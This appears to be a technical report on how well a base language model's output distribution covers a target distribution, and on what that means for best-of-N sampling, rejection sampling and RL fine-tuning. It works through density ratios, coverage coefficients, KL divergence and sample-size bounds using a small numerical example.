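# Distribution coverage in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning fine-tuning

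## What does it mean for one distribution to cover another?

In research on language models, coverage is the extent to which one probability distribution, the proposal, gives probability to the responses that are likely under another, the target. Samples are drawn from the proposal, and the target describes the samples that somebody would rather have. The idea is older than language models. Statisticians have long studied distributions that are hard to sample by drawing from an easier one and correcting for the difference. This correction works badly when the easier distribution rarely produces values that are likely under the harder one.

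The problem recurs with language models because the usual ways of improving their output start from what they already produce. A developer may draw many answers and keep the best one, or score the model's answers and train it on them. Neither method helps much if the samples never include a good answer.

### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A random draw picks one token, the token joins the text, and the computation starts again. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

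π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

Here x is the prompt, y the response and L its length in tokens. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that sampling one token at a time is exactly equivalent to sampling a whole response from this distribution. For a fixed prompt, we can therefore treat the model as a very long list of possible responses, each with a probability. Researchers often call such a distribution a policy. A response with high probability is typical of the model but not necessarily correct.

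In principle, a language model gives every possible output a probability above zero, because its final step, the softmax function, turns arbitrary scores into strictly positive probabilities. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Monkeys* that with unlimited samples any such model would eventually solve every problem. In practice, the probability of a correct answer can be too small to matter. In their experiments on a set of competitive programming problems, the Pythia family of small models produced no correct program in 10,000 attempts per problem. Decoding settings can also set some probabilities to exactly zero. Top-k sampling excludes all but the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling excludes all but the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, commonly 0.9 to 0.95. The proposal distribution therefore depends on both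 the model and its sampling settings.

### Density ratios, and a small example

π_ref denotes the base model, before the selection or training in question, and π* denotes the target. In most of this report, π_ref is the proposal. The density ratio of a response, also called its importance weight, is its target probability divided by its proposal probability, π*(y)/π_ref(y). A ratio of 1 means that the proposal produces the response exactly as often as the target does.

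Suppose that for some prompt the base model has only four possible responses.

| Response | Proposal π_ref | Target π* | Density ratio π*/π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.09 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| c | 0.009 | 0.4 | 44.4 |
| d | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 |

Response d is the most under-covered. A response is under-covered when the proposal gives it far less probability than the target does, so that the density ratio is large. Response a is over-covered, meaning that the proposal puts much of its probability on a response that the target rarely or (here) never gives. One proposal can have both faults, and in this case the 0.90 that π_ref puts on a is exactly the total probability that b, c and d lack relative to the target. Response b has the largest absolute shortfall, 0.41, but the density ratio is largest for d, which appears only once in a thousand samples, while b appears about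 once in eleven.

Official statisticians also use the terms under-coverage and over-coverage. Eurostat's *Glossary:Coverage* (2021) gives the example of a country's death statistics, which suffer from under-coverage if they leave out residents who die abroad and from over-coverage if they include non-residents who die in the country. A register either includes a death or omits it, whereas a language model's under-coverage or over-coverage is nearly always a matter of degree.

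Coverage also depends on which distribution is the proposal and which is the target. If π* is the proposal and π_ref the target, the ratios become infinite for a, 0.18 for b, about 0.02 for c and 0.01 for d. The ratio for a is infinite because π* never produces it. Response d, previously a hundred times too rare, is now a hundred times too common. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio under the target, is also asymmetric. It is about 2.8 for the table as printed and infinite with the roles exchanged. This asymmetry is useful. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) used several measures of mismatch to derive lower limits on the number of samples needed, and the asymmetric measures gave sharper limits than two symmetric ones.

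How well a model covers therefore depends on the target. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) even uses the base model to define the target rather than as the proposal. The paper estimates how often a fixed model does something rare and harmful, so the target is that model's distribution restricted to the harmful event, and the proposal is an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often.

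### Where the target comes from

The target usually reflects a judgement of quality. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) write r* for the true reward of a response, which might be the correctness of a proof or the helpfulness of a chat answer. Developers can't measure true helpfulness directly, so they train a reward model, r̂, to approximate it. In mathematics and programming, they can often use a verifiable reward instead, which marks a response right or wrong by comparing it with a known answer or running a unit test.

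The simplest way to use a score is best-of-N, which draws N responses from π_ref, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. If the score ranks d above c, c above b and b above a, best-of-10 in the example returns response a about 35 per cent of the time, b 56 per cent, c 8.6 per cent and d 1 per cent. This moves the output considerably closer to the target without changing the model. But d's probability rises only tenfold, and the target requires a hundredfold increase. Ten draws can raise a response's probability at most tenfold, because a response can only be returned if it is among the ten.

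Reinforcement learning fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that the improvement stays. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for verifiable rewards that *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, works in rounds:

1. Draw a group of responses to the same prompt from the current model.
2. Have the checker score each response.
3. Normalise the scores within the group, so that a response counts as good or bad relative to its companions.
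4. Adjust the model to make the better responses more probable and the worse ones less so, with a clip on how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability.

After the first update, the proposal is the current model rather than π_ref, so coverage can improve or deteriorate during training. At the start, though, a group of 16 in the example would contain d only 1.6 per cent of the time. No other group rewards d directly, though d may still gain indirectly because different responses share weights and often tokens. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N, but for methods like GRPO it says only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary, and that the matter is less well understood.

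Many versions of reinforcement learning add a penalty, of strength β, on the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model. The ideal result of such training has a known form, which Huang and colleagues also give:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r̂(x, y)/β)

The density ratio is proportional to exp(score/β). The target in the table would arise if response d scored 0.81β higher than c, c scored 2.08β higher than b, and training ruled out response a entirely. Because the formula multiplies each response's probability under π_ref, a response with zero probability under π_ref also has zero probability under the target.

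The usual algorithms for training a model to match such a target minimise the KL divergence averaged over the model's own samples. This form is "mode-seeking" because it heavily penalises outputs that are unlikely under the target but only weakly penalises omissions. A model that always answered b would have a divergence of only 0.69, despite missing half of the target's probability. If the average were taken under the target instead, the divergence would be infinite. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a proposal to find a model's low-reward outputs, using a mass-covering objective that penalises omissions.

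### What each fault costs

Over-coverage wastes samples. Nine in ten draws from π_ref are a, which has zero probability under the target. A different proposal might also assign 0.90 to a but divide the remaining 0.10 in the target's proportions, as 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. Each of those three responses would then have a density ratio of 10. Drawing ten times as many samples would fully compensate for the over-coverage, which may take a lot of compute, but the amount is predictable.

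Under-coverage is harder to fix by drawing more samples. A batch of 100 samples from π_ref misses d with probability 90 per cent, and a batch of 1,000 still misses it 37 per cent of the time. Truncated sampling can make some responses impossible to draw. If the four responses were single tokens, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 would keep only a and b, excluding c and d, which hold half of the target's probability.

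Poor coverage also makes estimates about the target unreliable. Importance sampling estimates a property of the target by drawing samples from the proposal and weighting each by its density ratio. Suppose we use batches of 100 samples to estimate how often the target gives d, where the true answer is 0.1. About 90 per cent of batches contain no d and give an estimate of 0. Another 9 per cent contain exactly one d, which has weight 100, and give an estimate of 1. The estimates average to the true answer, but practically every one is far from it. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but can also give infinite variance.

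For language models, this gets worse as responses get longer. The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, as Yang and colleagues point out, so small discrepancies compound. If the target gives each token of a 100-token response 1.1 times the probability that the proposal does, the ratio for the response is about 13,800.

They therefore accept some wasted samples to avoid giving real failures too little probability. To find runs in which an agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, they suggest steering the proposal towards any run that contains the delete command, even though many of those runs will lack the permissions. Steering towards too narrow a set would leave some real failures with almost no probability under the proposal and enormous weights if they ever appeared.

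*Optimality in importance sampling* (Llorente and Martino, 2025) shows that a proposal with extra probability in the right place can even give more accurate estimates than samples from the target itself. For the question about d, such a proposal would produce d far more often than one time in ten.

### Other uses of the word

Statisticians also use "coverage" to mean how often confidence intervals constructed in the same way contain the true value. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (2023) illustrates a Bayesian version of this idea with an approximate distribution that is deliberately too narrow. The test takes the region that holds 90 per cent of the approximation's probability, draws 1,000 points from the true distribution, and counts how many land inside. Fewer than the expected 900 or so do, so the approximation is overconfident.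 This test checks stated uncertainty and doesn't indicate how many samples it will take to get a wanted response.

The other meaning is much easier to confuse with the density-ratio sense because both appear in the same literature. Brown and colleagues use coverage to mean the share of problems that a model solves with at least one of its samples. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), likewise measures coverage by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If p is the chance that one sample solves a given problem, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

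The two senses agree when the target is the base model restricted to its correct responses. The restriction divides each correct response's probability by p, so all of them have the same density ratio, 1/p. The two senses differ when the target also reweights the correct responses relative to one another. Suppose a checker accepts b, c and d. Then p is 0.1, and 100 samples contain a correct response with probability 99.997 per cent, but they contain d with probability less than 10 per cent. This difference matters when a user wants d in particular, perhaps because it is the one elegant solution, rather than any program that works.

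When k is large, pass@k also barely distinguishes problems a model solves often from problems it rarely solves. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts a problem as covered if any of 1,024 samples solves it. Under that definition, a base model covered both a programming question it answered correctly 375 times and a competition mathematics question it answered correctly once.

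## How is coverage measured?

In the four-response example, a response drawn from the target has a density ratio of 5.6 with probability 0.5, 44.4 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.1. Five common measures of coverage summarize this distribution of ratios in different ways. Some depend mainly on the largest ratio and others on how much of the target's probability falls on responses with high ratios, so two measures can give opposite rankings of the same two base models. Higher values mean worse coverage on all five measures, unlike pass@k, where higher is better.

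### The largest ratio and the average ratio

The uniform coverage coefficient is the largest density ratio over all responses:

C_∞ = max over y of π*(y)/π_ref(y)

In the example, C_∞ is 100 because of response d. A small C_∞ is a strong guarantee, because no response is more than C_∞ times rarer under the base model than under the target. But a single response can make C_∞ large, even if the target almost never gives it. If the target gave a fifth response, e, once in 100,000 draws and the base model gave it once in a billion, C_∞ would rise to 10,000.

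With continuous data, such as points blurred by random noise, the largest ratio can be infinite. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, add that in high dimensions it may be finite but still too large to be useful. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, think that for language models the largest ratio is unlikely to be bounded for any reasonable target, given how long responses have become, unless the reward is binary (right or wrong).

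The coverage coefficient takes the average ratio under the target instead:

C = Σ_y π*(y) × π*(y)/π_ref(y)

Responses b, c and d contribute 2.8, 17.8 and 10.0, for a total of 30.6. Response c contributes the most because it is four times as likely as d under the target. The extra response e would add only 0.1. C is 1 when the two distributions are identical, and it cannot exceed C_∞.

This coefficient comes from the theory of offline reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a fixed dataset. It is useful because it carries an error bound from one distribution over to another. If Δ(y) is the size of a reward model's error on response y, then

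average of Δ under π* ≤ √(C × average of Δ² under π_ref)

Huang and colleagues use this inequality in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. In the example, a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the base model's own responses could have an average error as high as 0.55 under the target. Sriraman and Block object that C's special role comes from the choice of squared error. They see no a priori reason to prefer C to other measures of coverage if we judge a reward model by how often it ranks two responses wrongly.

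The coverage coefficient C is also directly related to the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (π*/π_ref − 1)² under the proposal. Expanding the square shows that this divergence equals C − 1. Sriraman and Block use this definition, which gives 29.6 for the example. Huang and colleagues include a factor of one half, which gives ½(C − 1), or 14.8. The two versions differ only in scale, but anyone copying a formula from one paper into another has to check which version it uses, because a penalty of strength β on the version without the one half equals a penalty of strength 2β on the version with it. This report uses the version without the one half.

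Papers also use different definitions and notation. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) defines coverage as the chi-squared divergence, so perfect coverage is 0 rather than 1. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses Cov for the average density ratio, although elsewhere the symbol usually stands for the coverage profile described below. That paper also bounds the coefficient between the ideal policies for two reward models when both policies train from the same base model with the same KL penalty β. If the reward models' scores never differ by more than δ, apart from a constant shift, the coefficient is at most exp(2δ/β), which is about 2.7 when δ is half of β.

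### When the two coefficients are far apart

Huang and colleagues point out that softmax policies can have an exponentially large C_∞ while C stays close to constant. Such a target policy multiplies the base model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward, which shifts probability toward high-reward responses. The multiplier is largest for the response with the highest reward, but the target may still give that response little probability because the base model gave it very little.

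A concrete case shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that responses come in grades from 0 to 100, and that under the base model each grade is half as likely as the one below. A KL penalty with β of about 5.5, and scores that rise by one point per grade, produce a target under which each grade is 0.6 times as likely as the one below. The density ratio then grows by a factor of 1.2 with each grade:

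ratio at grade k = 0.8 × 1.2^k

C_∞, the largest ratio, is about 66 million and occurs at grade 100. But the target gives a grade of 10 or more only 0.6 per cent of the time, and below grade 10 no ratio exceeds 4.2. The average ratio is 1.14. The base model's coverage of the target is therefore almost perfect when measured by the average ratio, but extremely poor when measured by C_∞.

The average ratio stays small only because the target's probability falls faster than the ratio rises, so the target rarely gives the responses with the highest ratios. If a weaker penalty made each grade 0.9 times as likely as the one below, the average ratio would also grow exponentially with the number of grades. If the target always gave the same response, both coefficients would equal one divided by that response's probability under the base model. For d, both would be 1,000.

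### The average logarithm

The KL divergence puts a logarithm inside the average:

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π*(y) × log(π*(y)/π_ref(y))

With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats, and the example gives 0.86 + 1.52 + 0.46 = 2.84 nats. The logarithm makes KL much less sensitive to extreme ratios. If the base model gave d once in 10,000 draws instead of once in 1,000, with the difference added to a's probability, C_∞ would rise from 100 to 1,000 and C from 30.6 to 120.6, but KL would rise only from 2.84 to 3.07.

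KL divergence is convenient for language models because the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. But it generally grows with response length, even if the model is equally accurate at every token.

KL, log C and log C_∞ are all Rényi divergences, a family that Block and Polyanskiy use alongside several others. Divergences of higher order give more weight to large ratios, and KL ≤ log C ≤ log C_∞ always holds. A small C_∞ therefore implies that KL and C are also small, but a small KL does not guarantee that either C or C_∞ is small. Here KL is 2.84, log C is 3.42 and log C_∞ is 4.61.

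### How much of the target is under-covered

None of these three numbers answers a practical question: how much of the target is so rare under the base model that a given number of samples will probably miss it? Chen and colleagues introduced the coverage profile for this purpose. It is a function of a threshold N:

Cov_N(π* ‖ π_ref) = probability under π* that π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≥ N

In the example, Cov_10 is 0.5, because c and d have ratios above 10 and together make up half of the target. Cov_50 is 0.1, because only d has a ratio above 50. Coverage at a given threshold depends on which ratios exceed it, not on how far they exceed it. If d's ratio were ten times larger, Cov_50 would still be 0.1, but Cov_500 would rise from 0 to 0.1.

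The E_M-divergence is a smoother relative. Multiply all of the proposal's probabilities by M, and add up whatever target probability still sticks out above them:

E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y max(π*(y) − M × π_ref(y), 0)

Multiplying the proposal by M = 10 gives 0.9 for b, 0.09 for c and 0.01 for d. This covers b's target probability but falls short by 0.31 for c and 0.09 for d, so E_10 is 0.40. For M = 50, only d falls short, and E_50 is 0.05. At M = 1, E_M is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Here it is 0.90, which equals the base model's probability of producing a, an output with zero probability under the target. Information theorists first used the divergence E_M to study communication channels, and it later became important in differential privacy.

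E_M is also the total variation distance from the target to the nearest distribution whose density ratio relative to π_ref never exceeds M. For M = 10, that distribution assigns probability 0.90 to b, 0.09 to c and 0.01 to d, and its distance from the target is 0.40. Because of this interpretation, Sriraman and Block consider E_M a natural measure for methods that only draw samples and choose among them.

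| Threshold (N or M) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 44 | 45 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cov_N | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E_M | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0 |

The two differ most just below a jump in the profile. Between thresholds of 44 and 45, Cov drops from 0.5 to 0.1 because c passes from one side to the other, while E barely moves. At 44, the profile counts all of c as under-covered although it is short by only 0.004. Sriraman and Block give the exact relation:

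E_M = Cov_M − M × (probability under π_ref that the ratio is at least M)

For M = 10 this is 0.5 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.40. E_M can therefore never exceed Cov_M. It is also at least half of Cov_2M, because a response with a ratio of at least 2M still has at least half of its target probability uncovered after the model's probability is multiplied by M. In the example at M = 50, E_M equals this lower limit, 0.05.

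### What one measure implies about another

The coverage profile determines all the other measures. C_∞ is the threshold beyond which the profile is zero. C is the area under the profile. In the example, the profile is 1 for thresholds up to 5.6, 0.5 from there to 44.4, and 0.1 from there to 100, so the area is again 30.6. Chen and colleagues relate the profile to KL through the logarithm of the density ratio for responses drawn from the target. KL is the mean of this log ratio, and the profile is the tail of its distribution.

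A mean limits a tail, but often only loosely. Since C is an average of positive numbers, the target probability of ratios above N can be at most C/N. At N = 50 that gives 0.61. For KL, Chen and colleagues prove that for any N of at least e (about 2.72)

Cov_N ≤ KL/log(N/e)

The proof uses a lemma by Block and Polyanskiy that applies to every f-divergence. An f-divergence is the average, under the proposal, of a convex function f of the density ratio. KL, chi-squared and E_M are examples, and for KL the function is f(r) = r log r − r + 1. Each unit of target probability with ratio r contributes f(r)/r to the divergence, which increases with r when r is above 1. Under-covered responses, those with a ratio of at least N, therefore contribute at least Cov_N × f(N)/N in total. The other responses contribute zero or more, so the whole divergence is at least this large. For KL, f(N)/N is log N −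 1 + 1/N, and dropping the 1/N gives the bound above.

At N = 50 the bound is 2.84/2.91, or 0.97, while the true value is 0.1. The bound therefore allows nearly all of the target's probability to be on responses under-covered by a factor of at least 50, although d is the only such response. At N = 10 the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information. At N = 1,000 it is still 0.48, though no response has a ratio close to 1,000. Most of the example's KL comes from b and c, whose ratios are below 50, but the bound uses only the total KL and so cannot separate their contribution from that of a few very high ratios.

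Yet nobody can improve the bound much without knowing more about the distributions. If the target gives one response a probability of 0.1, the proposal gives it 0.002, and both put the remaining probability on a second response, the ratio is 50 and Cov_50 is again 0.1. The KL divergence is only 0.30, and the bound gives 0.102, which is almost exactly right. Chen and colleagues use this kind of pair to show that the bound is nearly tight in the worst case. Two problems can have the same Cov_50 but KL divergences that differ by a factor of more than nine.

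Bounding KL from coverage requires knowing the coverage at every threshold. Chen and colleagues show that if Cov_N × log N is at most K at every threshold N, then KL is at most K × (1 + log(log C_∞/K)). In the example, K is 1.90, so the bound is 3.6 nats, while the true KL is 2.84 nats.

When the base model can't produce some of the target's responses, some measures become infinite and others stay finite. In the example, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 removed c and d when each response was a single token. C_∞, C and KL are then all infinite, and would be even if the target gave the missing responses one time in a million. The profile and E_M are much more informative here because they level off at 0.5. Half of the target's probability is on responses that the base model can't produce, and raising the coverage threshold doesn't change that.

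### Right-or-wrong rewards

With a verifiable reward, the natural target is often the base model restricted to its correct responses. All of these have the same density ratio, 1/p, where p is the chance that one sample is correct, so the largest ratio and the average ratio coincide:

C = C_∞ = 1/p

KL is log(1/p), Cov_N is 1 up to N = 1/p and 0 beyond it, and E_M is 1 − Mp until it reaches 0, so p alone determines all five measures. If a checker accepts b, c and d, p is 0.1, both coefficients are 10, and KL is 2.3 nats.

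The smallest possible coefficient for a target made up entirely of correct responses is 1/p. If the target weights those responses differently from the base model, the ratios become uneven, and C is 1/p multiplied by one plus the chi-squared divergence between the target and the restricted base model. The original target in the example favors c and d much more than the base model does. Its coefficient of 30.6 is the product of 10, from restricting the base model to correct responses, and 3.06, from changing their relative weights.

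*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures response coverage by averaging 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of a response with the highest possible reward. For each prompt, 1/p is the average number of draws needed to get such a response. The average over prompts depends heavily on the hardest ones. Suppose the model has a 50 per cent chance on nine prompts and a 0.1 per cent chance on the tenth. The average of 1/p is about 102, even though the model is right 45 per cent of the time overall. If the tenth prompt were impossible, the average would be infinite. Chen and colleagues also average their profile over prompts, but their Cov_50 would be 0.1 in both cases, since one prompt in ten is under-covered by a factor of 50 or more.

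### Coverage passes from data to task

A model learns to imitate its training data, but users care about some task. Coverage connects the two, because the density ratio between a task target π_T and a model π̂ is a product of two ratios with the data distribution π_D in between:

π_T/π̂ = (π_T/π_D) × (π_D/π̂)

If the product exceeds M₁, then either the first ratio exceeds some chosen M₂ or the second exceeds M₁/M₂. Chen and colleagues turn this into a chain rule:

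Cov_M₁(π_T ‖ π̂) ≤ M₂ × Cov_{M₁/M₂}(π_D ‖ π̂) + Cov_M₂(π_T ‖ π_D)

The first term is the part of the data that the model covers badly. It is multiplied by M₂ because the responses the model covers badly may be exactly the ones needed for the task. The last term is the part of the task that the data cover badly.

Suppose 10 per cent of the responses in the data are correct, and the task target is the data restricted to them. The first ratio is then 10 for every correct response. With M₂ = 10, the last term is zero because only ratios strictly above the threshold count. If the model under-covers 1 per cent of the data by a factor of more than 100, it under-covers at most 10 per cent of the task by a factor of more than 1,000. The model inherits the data's coverage of the task, but the threshold and the bound on the under-covered share are both 10 times larger than for the data.

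Measuring coverage relative to the data can hide the loss of a rare skill. If correct responses make up only 1 per cent of the data and the model leaves out exactly those, its coverage profile relative to the data is at most 0.01 at high thresholds, which looks excellent. Its profile relative to the task, however, is 1 at every threshold. Good coverage of the data indicates good coverage of a task only when the uncovered share is small compared with the task's share of the data.

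### Which of these can researchers estimate?

A density ratio requires a response's probability under both the base model and the target. A developer can get the first from the model, but the second is often unknown, because no one has a formula for the probability that a person writes a particular answer. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn that neither KL nor the coverage profile can in general be estimated when the target is a data distribution. A developer can still use the data to compute the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y) over responses from the target. Cross-entropy equals KL plus the target's entropy, a measure of its randomness, so it is an upper bound on KL. In the example, the cross-entropy is 3.78 nats and KL is 2.84.

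The main exception is a target that is itself a language model, such as a teacher that a smaller model is meant to copy. Both probabilities are then available, so one can draw responses from the teacher and count how many have a ratio above N. This works well because each response counts as either 0 or 1. If Cov_50 is 0.1, an estimate from 400 draws has a standard error of 0.015. The ratios averaged to estimate C have no such limit, so a response too rare to appear among the 400 may have a ratio large enough to dominate the true average.

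Coverage is moderately difficult to measure for targets defined by a reward model and a KL penalty. The formula gives their density ratios up to a constant, which researchers have to estimate from the base model's samples. This estimate is unreliable if the highest-scoring responses rarely appear. Right-or-wrong targets are the easiest because they only require estimating p.

| Measure | Meaning | Can researchers estimate it? |
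|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage coefficient, C_∞ | The largest density ratio of any response | Not from samples in general, since the worst response may never appear; for the base model restricted to correct responses it is 1/p |
| Coverage coefficient, C | The average density ratio under the target | Only with known ratios, and unreliably if rare responses have very large ones; also 1/p in the restricted case |
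| KL divergence | The average logarithm of the density ratio under the target | Only with known ratios; cross-entropy gives an upper bound from target samples alone |
| Coverage profile, Cov_N | The share of the target that is under-covered by a factor of N or more | Yes, with samples from the target and both sets of probabilities; otherwise only through stand-ins |
| E_M-divergence | The target probability left uncovered after multiplying the proposal by M | Under the same conditions as the profile |

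## How many samples does it take to reach a target?

The number of samples needed depends on what they are for. In the four-response example, it takes 100 draws on average to produce one response that follows the target distribution exactly, but only ten to produce one that a checker accepts. Throughout this section, we assume that whoever selects among the draws knows each one's true reward or, where the method needs it, its density ratio.

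### Rejection sampling

John von Neumann described rejection sampling in 1951. It turns draws from the proposal into an exact draw from the target, provided that no density ratio exceeds a known number M:

1. Draw a response y from π_ref.
2. Divide its density ratio by M, which gives a number between 0 and 1.
3. Accept y with that probability. Otherwise discard it and draw again.

In the example, M is 100. The sampler never accepts a, accepts b 5.6 per cent of the time and c 44 per cent of the time, and always accepts d. On any one draw, the chance of both drawing and accepting b is 0.09 × 0.056 = 0.005. For c it is 0.004 and for d 0.001, so the accepted responses occur in the target's proportions of 5 to 4 to 1. These chances add up to 0.01, which is 1/M. For any target, the chance of drawing and accepting a response y is π*(y)/M, because π_ref(y) cancels. Summed over all responses, this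 is 1/M, so the sampler accepts one draw in M on average.

The probability that all N draws fail is (1 − 1/M)^N, which is at most exp(−N/M). Drawing M × log(1/δ) times is therefore enough to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, about 230 draws are enough for a 90 per cent chance of success.

Since M has to be at least C_∞, a single rare response can greatly increase the number of draws that exact sampling needs. The extra response e from the previous section would raise the average from 100 draws to 10,000.

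### Allowing a small error

A sampler needs fewer samples if it sets M below the largest ratio and always accepts a response whose ratio exceeds M. With M = 50, it accepts b 11 per cent of the time, c 89 per cent and d always. Response d would need an acceptance probability of 200 per cent to reach its target share, so it gets only about half that share. The accepted responses are 52.6 per cent b, 42.1 per cent c and 5.3 per cent d, a total variation distance of just under 0.05 from the target.

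If both samplers can make at most 200 draws and return a random rejected draw when they accept nothing, the capped sampler's total error is about 0.05 and the exact sampler's is 0.12. The exact sampler's error is higher because it accepts nothing 13 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the capped sampler. It would need a limit of about 290 draws to match the capped sampler's error.

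No other way of choosing among the draws can do much better than capped rejection sampling. Block and Polyanskiy consider every possible selection rule, including rules that know the target perfectly. With N draws, a rule can raise a response's probability to at most N times its probability under π_ref, and the closest that such a distribution can come to the target is E_N. The error is therefore at least 0.40 with ten draws and at least 0.05 with 50. Reaching an error of 0.1 requires at least 40 draws, and reaching 0.01 requires at least 90. Capped rejection sampling brings the error down to about E_M with a few times M draws, where the multiple grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy wanted. E_M therefore determines the number of samples needed up to a logarithmic factor.

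Often we know only a single divergence, not the whole E_M curve. Block and Polyanskiy show that in this case, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reaching an error of ε takes at most about χ²/ε draws if we know the chi-squared divergence and exp(KL/ε) if we know the KL divergence. For ε = 0.05 in the example, these formulas give about 590 draws and more than 10²⁴, although 200 are enough. The formulas overestimate this much because they have to hold for the worst pair of distributions with the given divergence. In the worst pair, the target gives one response a probability of 2ε and the proposal gives it only ε/N, so N draws leave an error of at least ε. Knowing only the total variation distance doesn't help, because it can be modest even if the proposal never produces some of the target's responses.

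### Finding one good response

If any correct response will do, the chance of success with N draws is pass@N, or 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a checker that accepts b, c and d, p is 0.1, so 22 draws give a 90 per cent chance of success and 44 draws give 99 per cent. An exact draw from the target needed 230 draws for a 90 per cent chance.

The difference arises because matching the target requires discarding correct responses. A user who keeps the first correct response gets b 90 per cent of the time, c 9 per cent and d 1 per cent, as in the base model. The target wants d ten times as often, and a sampler can raise d's share only by throwing away other correct answers. Rejection sampling discards 17 of every 18 b's. It takes 100 draws because finding a correct response takes 10, and giving d its share multiplies that by another 10. In general, the number of draws needed for exact sampling is 1/p multiplied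 by the largest density ratio between the target and the base model restricted to correct responses. Somebody who just needs a working program needs 1/p draws, but matching the distribution of a particular programmer's programs takes more, because the sampler must also reproduce that programmer's rare habits at the right frequency.

### How far best-of-N falls short

Best-of-N is usually judged by whether its average reward matches the target's, not by how closely it imitates the target. The analysis of rejection sampling still applies. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring response in any batch of draws, so its average reward is at least that of a rejection sampler choosing from the same batch. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a rejection sampler within ε of the target in total variation has an average reward at most ε below the target's. Sriraman and Block use this argument in their analysis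 of best-of-N. In the example, it guarantees that the average reward of best-of-200 is at most 0.05 below the target's for any such reward.

Chen and colleagues state the corresponding result with the coverage profile, also for rewards between 0 and 1. If Cov_M is at most one half and N is at least 2M × log(1/ε), best-of-N's average reward falls short of the target's by at most

Cov_M(π* ‖ π_ref) + ε

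They also prove that, for any base model and target, there is a right-or-wrong reward for which the shortfall is at least ½ × Cov_2N. The proof uses a deliberately difficult reward that counts only responses with a ratio of at least 2N as correct. The base model gives those responses a total probability of at most Cov_2N/(2N), so N draws find one with probability at most half of Cov_2N, while the target produces one with probability Cov_2N. For N = 25 in the example, only d counts as correct. The target produces it 10 per cent of the time and best-of-25 finds it 2.5 per cent of the time, so the shortfall is 0.075, above the guaranteed minimum of 0.05.

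So if the reward can be anything, the shortfall follows the coverage profile up to constants and a logarithm. For a particular reward, it may be far smaller. When the checker accepts b, c and d, best-of-44 falls short by only 0.01, even though Cov_44 is 0.5.

### The exponential rule and long responses

Combining this result with the bound Cov_N ≤ KL/log(N/e) gives a rule of thumb. For the right-hand side to equal ε, N has to be roughly

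N ≈ exp(KL/ε)

Chen and colleagues derive the rule for tasks where a typical response in the training data has a constant chance of being correct. They measure KL divergence from the data to the model. Under the rule, halving the permitted shortfall squares the number of samples needed.

The rule's weakness is that KL generally grows with response length. Suppose the KL is 0.01 nats per token and we allow a shortfall of 0.1. For 100 tokens, the rule gives exp(10), or about 22,000 samples. For 1,000 tokens, it gives exp(100), or about 3 × 10⁴³, which would rule out best-of-N for any long reasoning.

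Chen and colleagues trained small models to find paths through layered graphs and saw no such explosion. As they increased the number of intermediate layers from 8 to 24, the KL divergence grew in proportion, but the coverage profile stayed the same. They had built the data to separate the two measures. Most of the graphs (94 per cent) had a single valid path, which the models learned. In another 5 per cent, half of the layers had a fork, and the right branch depended on a rule too hard to learn from the available data. A model that guesses at every fork has a density ratio of 16 on such a graph with 8 layers and 4,096 with 24. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio, so it grows with the number of layers. But these graphs can add at most 5 per cent to the coverage profile. The experiment shows that large KL and good coverage can occur together, but because the task is artificial, it doesn't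 show how often they do in ordinary text.

In the opposite case, the mismatch is spread evenly over all responses, so the log density ratio of a response drawn from the target is nearly always close to its mean, KL. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that about exp(KL) samples are then both necessary and sufficient for importance sampling. The coverage profile drops from near 1 to near 0 around N = exp(KL). With too few samples, the responses that carry most of the target's probability are usually missing, and the importance weights, which should average 1, nearly always average much less.

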